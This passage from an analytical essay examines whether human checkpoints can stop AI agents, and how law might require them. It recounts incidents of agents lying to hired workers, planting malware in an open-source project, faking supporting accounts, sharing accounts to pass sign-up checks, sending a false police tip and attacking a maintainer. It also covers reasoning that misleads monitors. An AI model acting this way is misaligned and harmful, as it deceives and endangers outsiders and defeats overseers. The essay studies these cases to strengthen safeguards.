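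The test is good evidence that a model of that generation would lie to a worker when the truth looked inconvenient, but weak evidence of how easily people are fooled, because it involved only one worker. That worker had already solved one puzzle, had just asked for a review, and might have helped even after an honest answer. People who apply for jobs on RentAHuman do so knowing that their customer may be software.

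METR later stopped helping agents that got stuck, although its staff still overrode refusals. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a test in which a GPT-4 agent had to obtain a consenting student's university password by phishing, which means sending a message that impersonates somebody trustworthy. The agent refused ten times, in about 6% of its actions, and then personalised its email with research about a different person of the same name. Staff would have intercepted the email, so the test could not measure whether a real recipient would believe it.

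### An agent presses a software maintainer

Three years later, an agent tried to deceive people who had not agreed to be involved. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether seven models could break into simulated computer networks and find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs. In 10 of them, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of that model's 43 runs.

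In the most serious run, Mythos 5 failed to find the data by the permitted routes. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where developers share code, and wrongly concluded that the machine downloaded software from a particular public project. It proposed a change to that project with malware hidden inside. The decision whether to accept the change fell to the project's maintainer, who had no connection with the test.

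A student at the University of Texas at Dallas, Sinan Can Demir, spotted the malware and warned the maintainer, according to SC World's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026). The agent altered the code, said the malicious part was left over from private testing, and kept urging the maintainer to accept the change. It also created a second account to support the change, posing as a user of the software who had done an independent review. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agent timed its fake endorsements to look like separate opinions, citing AISI's summary of the model's reasoning. The agent also emailed two developers, and some of the emails carried malicious downloads.

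Demir did not realise that he was arguing with software. With two accounts against him, he began to doubt his conclusion. He then ran the code in an isolated environment, used Claude to help evaluate it, and found that he was right. The maintainer closed the request.

Demir's warning protected the project but did not stop the agent. Anthropic's researchers, quoted by Deutscher (2026) in *Anthropic reveals Mythos 5 tried submitting malicious code to an open-source project*, write that the agent was still pressing the maintainers when it used up its text budget and the run ended. It had also considered starting again under a new identity. This is a real example of the weakness doubters would see in the earlier model of agreement and reporting, in which a single report ends the attempt.

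AISI itself learned of the attack on 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The team stopped all the runs within an hour. The unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, and AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked.

One agent also left public messages on GitHub with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A sign-up check gives much less protection when agents can share the accounts that pass it. GitHub suspended one account, and the agent appealed.

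### How unusual the test was

AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity, a configuration the public can't use. Some runs also had incorrect instructions that put the intended solution off limits, and nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Nine runs out of 43 is therefore not an estimate of how often an ordinary customer's agent would behave this way. But the incorrect instructions cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly.

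AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but judged that in several cases the margin was narrow, "resting on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier".

This incident is reasonably encouraging for people who trust human chokepoints. Two people with no warning and no special authority stopped one of the strongest models available, even though it invented allies and argued back. But the project also needed a stranger to inspect the code, persist when two apparent colleagues disagreed, and know how to test it safely. Nobody knows how many other projects would have had someone like Demir. A better measure would be the share of such requests that maintainers reject across hundreds of projects.

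### What the agent believed

In August, AISI could not say whether Mythos 5 knew it was acting against real people. The agent's reasoning contained evidence both that it knew and that it did not, and it sometimes called the people "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the incident on a simulated internet. During a long task, a model periodically writes a summary of its progress and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the malicious submission, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the test, and let the model continue. Separately, they asked it whether the attack would harm anyone.

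With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would be harmful and out of scope. With 16 additions, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples.

Mythos 5 often justified itself with bad inferences. For example, it concluded that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, but a human who used such an assistant would have had the same file. All the inferences that the researchers classed as clearly invalid favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, so they suspect motivated reasoning.

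*Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) opens by stating that the model kept attacking after it was told its targets were real. That evidence comes from the replays. In the live incident, people told the agent that its code was malicious, which is different from telling it that its targets were real.

In the replays, six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Opus 5.5, never attacked, perhaps partly because it more often suspected that its behaviour was being tested. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found such attacks more often in GPT-6 Astra than in two earlier OpenAI models. Järviniemi and colleagues left Astra out of their replay comparison because it recognised simulations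 so readily.

Whether the agent is lying or has reasoned its way into a mistake makes little difference to a maintainer, since the malware is the same. It matters more to anyone who supervises an agent by reading its explanations. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look acceptable. An owner who approves an action based on the agent's own account can be misled in the same way.

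The gap between the models' actions and their statements suggests a partial remedy. A supervisor could ask a fresh copy of the model directly about the proposed action, without asking it to complete the task. In the replays, Mythos 5's judgments of the attack were much better when it was answering a question than when it was working towards a goal.

### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported other unintended actions on real websites. One involved Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic had told to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. On 18 July, it filled in a form on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, saying it might have information about a case. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the tip was marked as spam in the site's records and was never forwarded to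 police. In another incident, a model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them.

Anthropic describes most of the behaviour as "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task. Mythos 5's behaviour on GitHub also fits that description.

Detectives did not chase the false lead because the tip was marked as spam. But the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, so they had no reason before then to ask who had sent it. When a message is discarded, as when a request is ignored in the earlier model, the sender can still try somewhere else. Demir's public warning was more useful because GitHub, the maintainer and other users could all read it.

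### Experiments on persuasion

Incidents show that something can happen, whereas experiments with a comparison group can show how often. Most experiments on AI persuasion measure opinions.

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi et al., 2025), 900 people debated a topic online with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age and education. When GPT-4 had those facts, it was more persuasive than human opponents in 64% of the comparisons where one did better than the other. Without them, its advantage over human opponents was not statistically significant.

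*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025), by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports a far larger study, which tested 19 models on 707 political issues with almost 77,000 participants in the United Kingdom. Personalisation had only a small effect here. Extra training for persuasion made a model up to 51% more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it up to 27% more persuasive. Models persuaded people mostly by making many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive tended to make those claims less accurate. A person who can check the claims therefore has some defence, but the participants had short conversations and little reason to check.

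Neither experiment asked people to give anything up. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) came closer in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They paid 1,242 people to take part in an online quiz, where a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to steer the quiz takers towards right or wrong answers. The quiz takers followed Claude's advice about 68% of the time and human advice about 60% of the time. When Claude argued for wrong answers, they scored lower and earned less.

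This is evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not do much better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. It doesn't refute the prediction, because the human persuaders had a financial incentive but were not professionals, and a quiz taker who trusted the wrong advice lost very little money.

### From opinion to action

Success at changing people's opinions may not predict success at getting them to act. Someone can change their mind about a tax and do nothing about it, or carry a parcel without changing their mind about anything.

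*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (2026) tested whether AI models could get people to act, using conversations with nearly 15,000 people about real petitions and charitable donations. The conversations increased the share who signed a petition by 19.7 percentage points. Giving people more information, which works well for changing opinions, showed no such benefit for getting them to act. The effects on attitudes also did not predict the effects on behaviour, so forecasts of what agents could make people do should not rest on opinion studies alone.

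Signing a petition takes a few seconds, and most people consider it respectable. It is much more like running a harmless errand than releasing a blocked payment as a bank employee.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) studied how trust builds over time in romance scams. For a week, 22 people exchanged messages with human operators and AI agents, without knowing that some of their partners were software. At the end, their partners asked them to install a harmless app. Participants complied with 46% of the AI agents' requests and 18% of the human operators'. With so few participants, the difference reflects only a handful of decisions, but it suggests that an AI agent can win someone's trust over a week of messages.

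### AI-written phishing

Phishing studies measure an action directly, usually a click on a link. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, divided 101 people into four groups. The click rate was 12% for ordinary phishing emails, 54% for emails that human experts had tailored to each recipient, 54% for fully automated AI emails, and 56% for AI emails with some human help.

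Each group had only about 25 people, so the AI emails could have been considerably better or worse than the experts' emails. The comparison with the ordinary emails is more reliable and shows that tailoring matters a great deal. An expert who needs half an hour to tailor an email to each target must choose targets carefully, but an AI agent can research everyone on a list.

In 2025, Heiding worked with Reuters to send emails written by commercial chatbots to 108 older volunteers, and about 11% clicked. The test had no comparison group, so it doesn't show whether AI helped. At that rate, an agent that wrote to 20 similar people would have about a 90% chance of getting at least one click.

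After clicking a phishing link, a person may still notice that the page is fake, and a bank may still block the payment. Phishing tests also give people almost no reason to stop and think, because a link looks like routine work. A request to lend someone a bank account is easier to recognize as a decision.

General training helps little. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) followed more than 19,500 employees of a Californian hospital system through ten simulated campaigns over eight months. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The content of the email mattered far more. Fewer than 2% clicked on a request to update a password, compared with about 31% for a supposed change to the holiday policy. The researchers did not use AI to write these emails, but an agent that can test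 many versions could easily find out which kind works.

### When the owner approves

Unlike a stranger, an owner who approves an agent's actions chose the agent, wants the task done and has usually seen it behave well many times. The owner may have stopped reading the approval requests, so the agent can get a bad action approved without deceiving anyone.

The best figures come from programming. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, normally asks before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users accept 93% of these requests, and cited approval fatigue as a reason for building an alternative.

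A 93% approval rate alone doesn't prove that people are careless. One owner might read everything and reject only the 7% of requests that are mistaken or dangerous, while another rejects 7% more or less at random, perhaps by pressing the wrong key. The first would catch every harmful request and the second about one in 14. A proper test would mix a few plainly bad requests in with the good ones and count how many owners approved them, early in a session and again after a hundred prompts.

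Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to have replaced approving every step with watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

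Interrupting an agent is a reasonable way to supervise its work on code, because a programmer can usually restore the previous version. It is much less suitable for payments or messages to strangers, because the interruption may come too late. It also requires somebody to be watching, so an agent that works overnight gets no interruptions.

Anthropic's alternative uses a second AI model to screen actions and block the risky ones. In the company's tests, the screening missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had exceeded its user's wishes, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. The relevant comparison is with a person who has already answered dozens of approval prompts that afternoon, and no published figure shows how many of the unwanted actions such a person catches. An attentive person might well catch more than 83%.

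If screening and spending limits handle routine actions, the owner has time to read the few remaining requests, such as those involving a new supplier or an irreversible payment.

### What helps people refuse

Demir could refuse to believe the agent because he knew how to read the code and run it safely to see what it did. He did not have to judge whether the other accounts sounded honest. Such specific knowledge seems far more useful than general awareness of scams, which did little for the hospital employees. A courier with a sealed parcel has nothing equivalent to inspect.

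Knowledge is of little use without time to apply it, which is why scammers invent emergencies. A proposed change to a software project can wait a week, and Demir used the delay to test his own conclusion. Delay can also make an attempt fail even when the deception works. The TaskRabbit worker believed the lie and did as asked, but took longer to answer than the login page allowed. If a bank holds every first payment to a new recipient for a day, customers have time to reconsider even if the bank hasn't detected a scam.

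The GitHub project also had two people looking at the same request. Suppose each person who checks a bad request would approve it 11% of the time, the click rate among the older volunteers. If two people must approve it and they judge independently, both will do so about 1.2% of the time, but if the second simply trusts the first, the figure stays at 11%. The agent exploited the same false appearance of independence when it used a second account to give Demir the impression that he was outnumbered, although he faced only one opponent.

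Checking through a separate channel can expose someone who is imitating a colleague. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about $25 million after a video call in which the other participants were AI-generated imitations of colleagues. Everyone who reassured the employee was on that call. A few months later, a Ferrari executive received messages and a call from someone imitating the company's chief executive. The executive asked for the title of a book that the real chief executive had recommended a few days earlier, and the caller hung up. People ran both frauds with AI tools, but asking for something the other side does not control, such as a call back to a number already on file, should work equally well against an AI agent.

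Finally, people need to be able to say no without suffering for it. The TaskRabbit worker depended on customers' reviews, and so had a reason to keep this customer happy. Most maintainers of free software are volunteers who lose no pay when they reject a contribution, but they can be harmed in other ways. After a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used charting library, rejected an agent's code, the agent published an attack on the maintainer. An employee who delays a genuine payment may get a complaint, and will get no thanks for most of the frauds they prevent.

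Employers can change that by treating mistaken refusals as a normal part of checking. A hiring platform could pay workers for time spent on jobs they report in good faith, and prevent customers from rating them for it. Someone who takes a $15 errand from a stranger usually knows little about its purpose, faces a deadline, has nobody to consult and gets paid only if they finish. A bank's payments team can have all the advantages this worker lacks if the bank will pay for the extra time and staff.

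## Should law require a person at these points?

Giving staff time to question payments costs a bank money and earns it nothing, so some banks may do it only if the law requires it. The law currently rarely requires a person to approve an agent's actions. More often, it requires the account to have an identified owner, either a person or a company. The owner can meet that requirement once and then leave the agent to work.

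### What the law requires now

European payment law comes closest to requiring a human act. Someone who pays online in the EU must normally pass strong customer authentication by giving at least two of three kinds of proof, such as a password and a phone. A new payment regulation would leave this mostly unchanged, according to a compromise text from the Council of the European Union (2026). An agent lacks the third kind of proof, which the text describes as properties of the body or behaviour that the body produces. But a password and a phone are enough, and an agent that works on its owner's devices may be able to use both. Passing the check therefore shows that the owner's credentials were used, but doesn't show that the owner was looking at the screen.

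The law firm Ashurst advises that this check applies when an agent starts a payment for its owner, and also when it sets up a mandate for payments that a merchant will start later. Under the Council's text, the customer authenticates only when setting up such a mandate, not for each later payment, such as a monthly gym fee. That exception covers payments the merchant starts without the customer's involvement. A shopping agent acts for the customer, so it fits the exception poorly. If the potter signs an AP2 mandate on Monday and the agent finds the right shoes on Thursday, the potter may still have to authenticate on Thursday.

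The new regulation is not yet law. *Two EU sites, two clocks* (Berryman, 2026) explains that the Council adopted its position on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 and that Parliament still has to hold its second reading. The rules would apply 21 months after they enter into force, according to HSF Kramer's *The new EU payments rulebook*. Even if the final text appears in January 2027, banks will not have to follow it until late 2028.

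One of its new duties, which would require payment firms to monitor transactions before carrying them out, could affect agents more than the authentication rule does. A firm that failed to monitor a payment would have to refund it in full if it was fraudulent. Firms would have to look for, among other things, behaviour that is unusual for the customer. A customer who has just started shopping through an agent will look unusual for a while, because the agent may buy from new shops at odd hours. A bank that must refund missed fraud has good reason to stop such purchases and check with the customer.

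Anti-money-laundering law, by contrast, requires banks to identify the customer, monitor the account and report suspicions, but not to find out whether a person or an agent ordered a payment. Lawmakers are extending these duties to digital tokens. An EU regulation that applies from July 2027 bans anonymous accounts at crypto firms, but not wallets that people hold themselves. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 American law, takes effect by January 2027. It puts stablecoin issuers under anti-money-laundering rules and requires them to be able to freeze tokens.

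Cloud providers have no general duty of this kind. In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some customers who train powerful AI models. The comment period closed that April, and the Biden administration left office without issuing a final rule. The proposal would have left a large gap, since American customers would only have had to show that they were not foreign.

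Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Developers must design these systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard their output and stop them. The article does not require a person to approve each action, except that two people must separately confirm a match when a system identifies somebody remotely from their face or other biometric data. The list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring and recruitment, but not ordinary shopping and payments. If Luna, the agent that hired staff for the San Francisco shop, had operated in Berlin, Article 14 would probably have covered the hiring but not the purchase of the shop's stock.

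Article 14 may not bind anyone yet. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the duties for listed uses until December 2027 at the latest. By May 2026, negotiators had reached a political agreement on changes to the Act, according to Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026).

Several American states have instead legislated about what an AI system is. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, counts bills in twelve states that deny AI systems legal personhood, consciousness or both. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee. Tennessee's law, which FastDemocracy dates to 28 April 2026, excludes AI, software and any type of machine from the meaning of "person" in the state's code. These laws only prevent courts from holding the software itself responsible, and do not require a person at any checkpoint.

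### DNA orders, a check worth keeping

Laboratories order synthetic DNA online, and some of it could help someone make a dangerous pathogen. Yudkowsky's story of an escaped AI begins with this kind of purchase. A group of DNA sellers has deliberately kept a human check on orders, and governments have encouraged it.

A seller that screens orders uses software to compare the requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the material. If the software finds a match, a trained employee examines the order, may ask the customer or their institution what it is for, and can refuse it.

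Most screening of gene synthesis orders is voluntary. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group founded in 2009, follow a common screening protocol and say they hold about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Sellers outside the group may screen as carefully, less carefully or not at all.

The rules in force in 2026 are mostly older and narrower. American law requires laboratories to register before they possess certain pathogens or some genetic material that could produce them, and exporters need a licence for some sequences. Neither rule requires sellers to check every order. A federal framework that came closer was to require federally funded researchers to buy only from sellers that screen orders, starting on 26 April 2025. Nine days later, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a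 new version.

Britain published voluntary guidance in 2024. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would require sellers to screen, but the European Parliament and the Council have to agree on a text before it binds anyone.

Even with these gaps, the check has advantages that a payment approval lacks. A specialist reviews flagged orders and can see exactly what the customer wants. Software clears the routine orders, so the specialist doesn't have to read thousands of harmless ones. A laboratory can usually wait a day for its DNA, and that delay is minor compared with the irreversible harm of an epidemic.

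It also works against both of the threats that an identity check alone fails to distinguish. An agent without an owner would have trouble showing that it belonged to a real laboratory, even if its order was harmless. A scientist with bad intentions could pass the customer check, but the sequence might still reveal that the order is dangerous. A payment contains nothing equivalent to the sequence for a bank to check.

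Screening costs money, though, and sellers who screen compete on price with sellers who do not. A law requiring all sellers to screen would remove that disadvantage, at least within one market. The cost would fall on sellers and, through higher prices and delays, on researchers, nearly all of whom have honest reasons for their orders.

### Approving 2.9 million payments

Payments are much harder to check by hand. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that relying on a human in the loop for every agent action was "unlikely to be realistic" (*Agents of change*, speech to a European Central Bank forum, 2026).

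Requiring a person to approve every micropayment could cost a company more than the payments themselves. Suppose a company's agents make about 2.9 million payments in a month for data, computing time and similar services. At ten seconds each, approving them would take about 8,056 hours, or about 50 people working full time. At $20 an hour, that labor would cost $161,000, while the payments would total $116,000 at 4 cents each, the average for x402 payments in August.

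It could instead approve a budget, which takes minutes. The person then sees less, and a mistake can grow larger before anyone notices.

| What a person approves | Time per month | What could be lost before anyone looks |
|---|---|---|
| Every payment, for 10 seconds | 8,056 hours | One payment, about 4 cents |
| The one payment in 1,000 that software flags, for 2 minutes | 97 hours | Whatever the software misses |
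| A daily budget of about $3,900, for 5 minutes | 2.5 hours | One day's spending, about $3,900 |
| A monthly budget of $116,000, for 10 minutes | 10 minutes | The whole $116,000 |

The first row looks safest only if the 50 people stay alert, which approval fatigue makes very unlikely. For most companies, a daily budget plus flags would be a better use of about 100 hours.

Software can also catch some mistakes that a person with ten seconds to decide would miss. Munday notes that payment systems rely on the same input producing the same result, while an agent may phrase a request differently each time or retry it in unexpected ways. If an agent pays for the same report 400 times, each payment looks fine by itself, but a limit on repeated payments would stop this early.

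Breeden did not propose such a limit for shopping agents, but asked how users should consent to many transactions at once and who should bear the loss when an agent makes a mistake. For trading agents, which might all react to the same event in the same way, Breeden suggested exploring a switch that could stop trading across a whole market. That is a different kind of human check, in which an official watches the system and almost never intervenes.

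Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* reports that the British government asked in a July 2026 consultation whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for agents. Another law firm, Pinsent Masons, expects new rules on consent and authorisation.

### Registering wallets

Denton's list of possible rules for agents' access to money includes registration, and several of the other rules depend on it. A regulator cannot cap an agent's wallet, or cut it off in an emergency, without knowing which wallets belong to agents.

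A register would help most when something has gone wrong by accident. Suppose the potter's agent starts sending money to the wrong supplier. A payment firm could look up the wallet in the register, pause it and phone the potter. Without the register, the firm might see an odd pattern but have nobody to call. An unpaid worker could also use the register to find out whom to sue.

Regulators would first have to decide what counts as an agent's wallet. A regulator looking at the blockchain would have as much trouble as Hodge did separating agents from ordinary scripts. It would be simpler to register every wallet from which software can pay without a person's confirmation. That would cover many harmless scripts, but their owners would at least know that the rule applied to them.

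The burden would fall mainly on honest owners, and it need not be large. If each of the 150,000 Robinhood customers with accounts for outside agents spent ten minutes on a form, the total would be 25,000 hours. The company in the example would spend that much time approving micropayments in just over three months. The loss of privacy could matter more, because a register would link people's names to a detailed record of what their agents buy. Regulators could limit this by leaving the names with banks or wallet providers.

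Like other credentials for agents, a register would depend on proper identity checks, and owners with something to hide would stay off it. The rule would affect those owners only if someone, such as the token's issuer, the facilitator or the seller, had to refuse their money. Nearly all x402 payments use one stablecoin, so for now its issuer could enforce the rule across most of that market, but a strict rule would give people a reason to switch to another token. A rule that applied only above a monthly total would drive away fewer people and still cover any agent with enough money to rent a lot of computing power.

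### Capping what an agent can spend

A spending cap is easy to explain and works even if nobody is paying attention. It would have limited the damage in the midnight example to the amount of the cap. Many owners already set one, so the case for a law has to rest on harm to other people.

One such harm is an agent that supports itself. A server with eight advanced chips costs about $14,600 a month at the rate assumed earlier, so a wallet limited to $1,000 a month could not pay for one. A cap would slow an agent that needs a large machine if the limit applied to everything the agent controlled. If it applied to each wallet separately, 15 wallets could together pay for the server. Regulators would have to use the register to add up the spending of all wallets with the same owner.

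However, the amount of money an agent spends is a poor measure of how much harm it does. Mythos 5 tried to put malware into a software project, and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a false tip, both without spending any money. The walk around Porto's city hall cost €9. A spending cap low enough to prevent a suspicious errand would also prevent the potter's agent from ordering a box of packing tape.

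Spending caps would restrict growing businesses the most, since a shop restocking for Christmas may spend more in a week than it did all summer. A regulator could let verified owners apply for higher limits, as bank customers can. Applying would be harder for small firms than for large ones, which have staff to handle the paperwork.

If the law limited agents' wallets to $500 but did not limit personal cards, many people would probably give the agent their own card. The bank would then see less of what agents do than it did before the rule. This seems a good reason to set any legal cap high enough that it affects very few honest users, and to let owners choose lower limits.

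### Approval above a threshold

A threshold is meant to save people's attention for the payments that deserve it. European payment law already has a version of this. Its current detailed rules let a bank skip strong customer authentication for an online payment of up to €30. The bank must authenticate the customer again once the unchecked payments would total more than €100, or after five in a row, depending on which count it uses.

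Whether the bank counts the amount spent or the number of payments matters much more for an agent than for a person buying two coffees. An agent paying 5 cents at a time could make 2,000 purchases before reaching €100. If the bank counted payments instead, it would interrupt the owner after every five, or 25 cents' worth. Legislators wrote the rule with human shoppers in mind, so they had no reason to worry about this difference.

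A running total is essential in any case, as EMVCo's grocery example showed.

The amount of money involved is also a crude measure of which actions deserve attention. A $400 order that the potter can return for a refund needs less care than a $40 payment to an untraceable stranger. A better rule would require approval when an action is expensive, is hard to reverse, or involves a new recipient. Firms could write such rules now, but a law would need definitions that a court could apply, and people could dispute what "hard to reverse" means.

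Approval thresholds cause delays. If the agent requests approval for a cheap flight at 3 a.m., the fare may be gone by breakfast. Unless requests are rare, annoyed owners will raise the limit or approve without reading. A household might tolerate one or two requests a week, but a threshold that produces ten a day is too low, whatever the amount.

Requiring the user's approval does not stop an agent that serves a criminal, because the criminal will approve. A rule could instead give the decision to a third party such as the bank, which would be a much stronger safeguard but also much more expensive. Banks already do this for a small number of payments that look like fraud.

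### Telling workers who is asking

A duty to tell hired workers that the requester is an AI would make the TaskRabbit lie illegal. It is also the easiest of the proposals to comply with, since an honest customer only has to label the listing.

There are precedents in Washington State and the EU. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports that Washington now requires companion chatbots to identify themselves as non-human, but that law protects people who may become attached to a chatbot, not people it hires. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which was due to apply from 2 August 2026, is wider. It requires developers to design AI systems so that people who interact directly with them know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. It would seem to cover an agent that messages a courier in Lisbon.

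Who applies the label matters, since RentAHuman's own labels gave workers no information in February. A platform can see how a listing was submitted, so it could at least label those submitted through software instead of relying on what the customer enters. But workers would soon ignore the label if the same warning appeared on every listing that involved software.

The label also may not change how workers act if they already expect AI customers. An experiment could test this cheaply by posting the same harmless errand with and without the label, then comparing how many people accept it and how many ask what it is for. If the label made no difference, it would still serve workers' right to know, but it would not protect anyone else.

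A courier would learn more from the name of a responsible person and a short statement of the job's purpose. The platform could verify the name and keep it private unless someone complained. The stated purpose could be false, but a false written statement gives the police evidence and makes it harder for the customer to claim later that the agent misunderstood.

Dishonest customers would prefer platforms that ask fewer questions, but workers have some reason to stay on a platform that asks them, particularly if it also guarantees their pay.

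### Forbidding AI systems to own things

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is the most detailed attempt at an ownership ban. It would bar AI systems from serving as a company's officer, director or manager, and would not recognise them as able to own, control or hold title to property, including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything a system earned would belong to the person responsible for its "development, deployment, or operation".

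The bill had three committee hearings in the autumn of 2025 and was still in committee in the spring of 2026. The Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page lists the Alliance for Secure AI among its supporters and TechNet, a technology industry group, as an opponent. In November, Trau (2026) reported in *Ohio likely won't pass AI regulations before year ends* that lawmakers would probably miss their December deadline for AI rules in general. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, and a sponsor would have to reintroduce them.

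AI systems already cannot legally own property, so a ban would change little at first. It would mainly stop a court or a company from arguing otherwise, which could still be useful. The sponsor of a similar bill in Oklahoma wanted to keep companies from shifting "accidents onto the AI", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The Oklahoma House passed that bill 94 to 2 in March, but in June HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) described a law on AI in schools as one of the few exceptions to the state's lack of AI rules.

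A ban would not stop an agent that holds the keys to a digital wallet from spending the money. If a court cannot find an owner, the ban has no effect on the agent.

The Ohio wording also leaves some doubt about who the owner is. Suppose one company builds a model, a second turns it into a shopping agent, and the potter uses the agent to earn $500. All three had a part in its development, deployment or operation. The potter presumably gets the $500, but the bill does not specify this, and the question becomes serious if the agent has run up a debt. The bill's definition of an AI system's "owner" has the same problem, since it covers anyone who creates, controls, deploys or operates one. A later section does limit developers' liability, mainly to defective products and negligence.

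Other parts of the bill would do more to address harm than the ownership ban. They hold owners and users responsible for damage, require owners to supervise systems that could affect people's safety, and let a victim seek compensation from a parent company that deliberately left its AI subsidiary without enough money to pay. *Can AI be conscious in Ohio* objects that a blanket ban does not make companies more accountable. That criticism is fair for a bare ban like Tennessee's, but less so for Ohio's bill, which also has liability rules.

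The essay takes no firm position on legal personhood for AI systems. Some scholars think a limited form, like a company's, could one day give these systems a reason to behave productively and safely, because an agent with property would have something to lose in a lawsuit. But it would also have a lawful way to accumulate resources, which people who fear autonomous replication want to prevent. That risk seems to outweigh the possible benefit as long as nobody knows how to make an AI system care about losing its money.

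That uncertainty favours a ban with an end date. The Regulatory Review's article suggests that Oklahoma could have required legislators to renew the prohibition after ten years, or to review it if a scientific body found that the evidence had changed. It also notes that several states copied a list of forbidden legal persons that includes AI, the weather and atmospheric gases, so they may not have debated it for long. Ohio's bill declares that no AI system is conscious, but legislators can bar AI systems from owning property without declaring this, because a court can decide who owns a wallet without knowing whether the software is conscious.

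Companies might avoid such a law by forming elsewhere. American states usually let a company follow the internal rules of the state where it was formed, so Ohio's ban on AI managers might not reach a company that does business in Ohio but was formed in another state. A bill like Argentina's could attract companies seeking to do this, although it still provides for a human representative.

### People who take the blame

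Any of these rules could make the person at a checkpoint responsible without giving them real control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human operator in an automated system can absorb the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

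A 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, fits this pattern quite well. A self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Investigators found that the software had failed to identify her correctly and that the company had switched off the car's own emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over, had been looking at a phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation.

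The driver bore some of the blame, but Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove itself, and people are bad at that kind of work. A clerk who approves an agent payment every ten seconds would be in much the same position. If one of those payments financed a crime, the company could produce a record showing that a person had approved it.

Supporters of human approval can reply that the person should have real control. The AI Act takes this approach to high-risk systems by requiring the organisations that use them to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. A law could also have inspectors mix obviously bad requests in with the real ones. If a company's approvers fail to catch the bad requests, their signatures should not count as oversight.

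Making the firm pay for a failure also helps. Under the planned EU payment rules, the payment firm, not the employee on duty, would refund the customer if the firm failed to monitor transactions. The firm then has a reason to hire enough staff or build better software, and can choose whichever is cheaper.

Sometimes the law only needs someone to answer for the result, as with the unpaid rent on the potter's shop. Naming the responsible company would then be more honest than requiring a signature from an employee who has no time to read what they are signing.

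### Who gets shut out

Human checks also exclude people they are not meant to stop. A blind person may use an agent because shops' checkout pages don't work with a screen reader. If the law required a face scan for every purchase, this customer would lose much of the benefit. Even the best liveness product in the US government's tests turned away some genuine users. Those people can usually try again, but some people are probably turned away more often than others.

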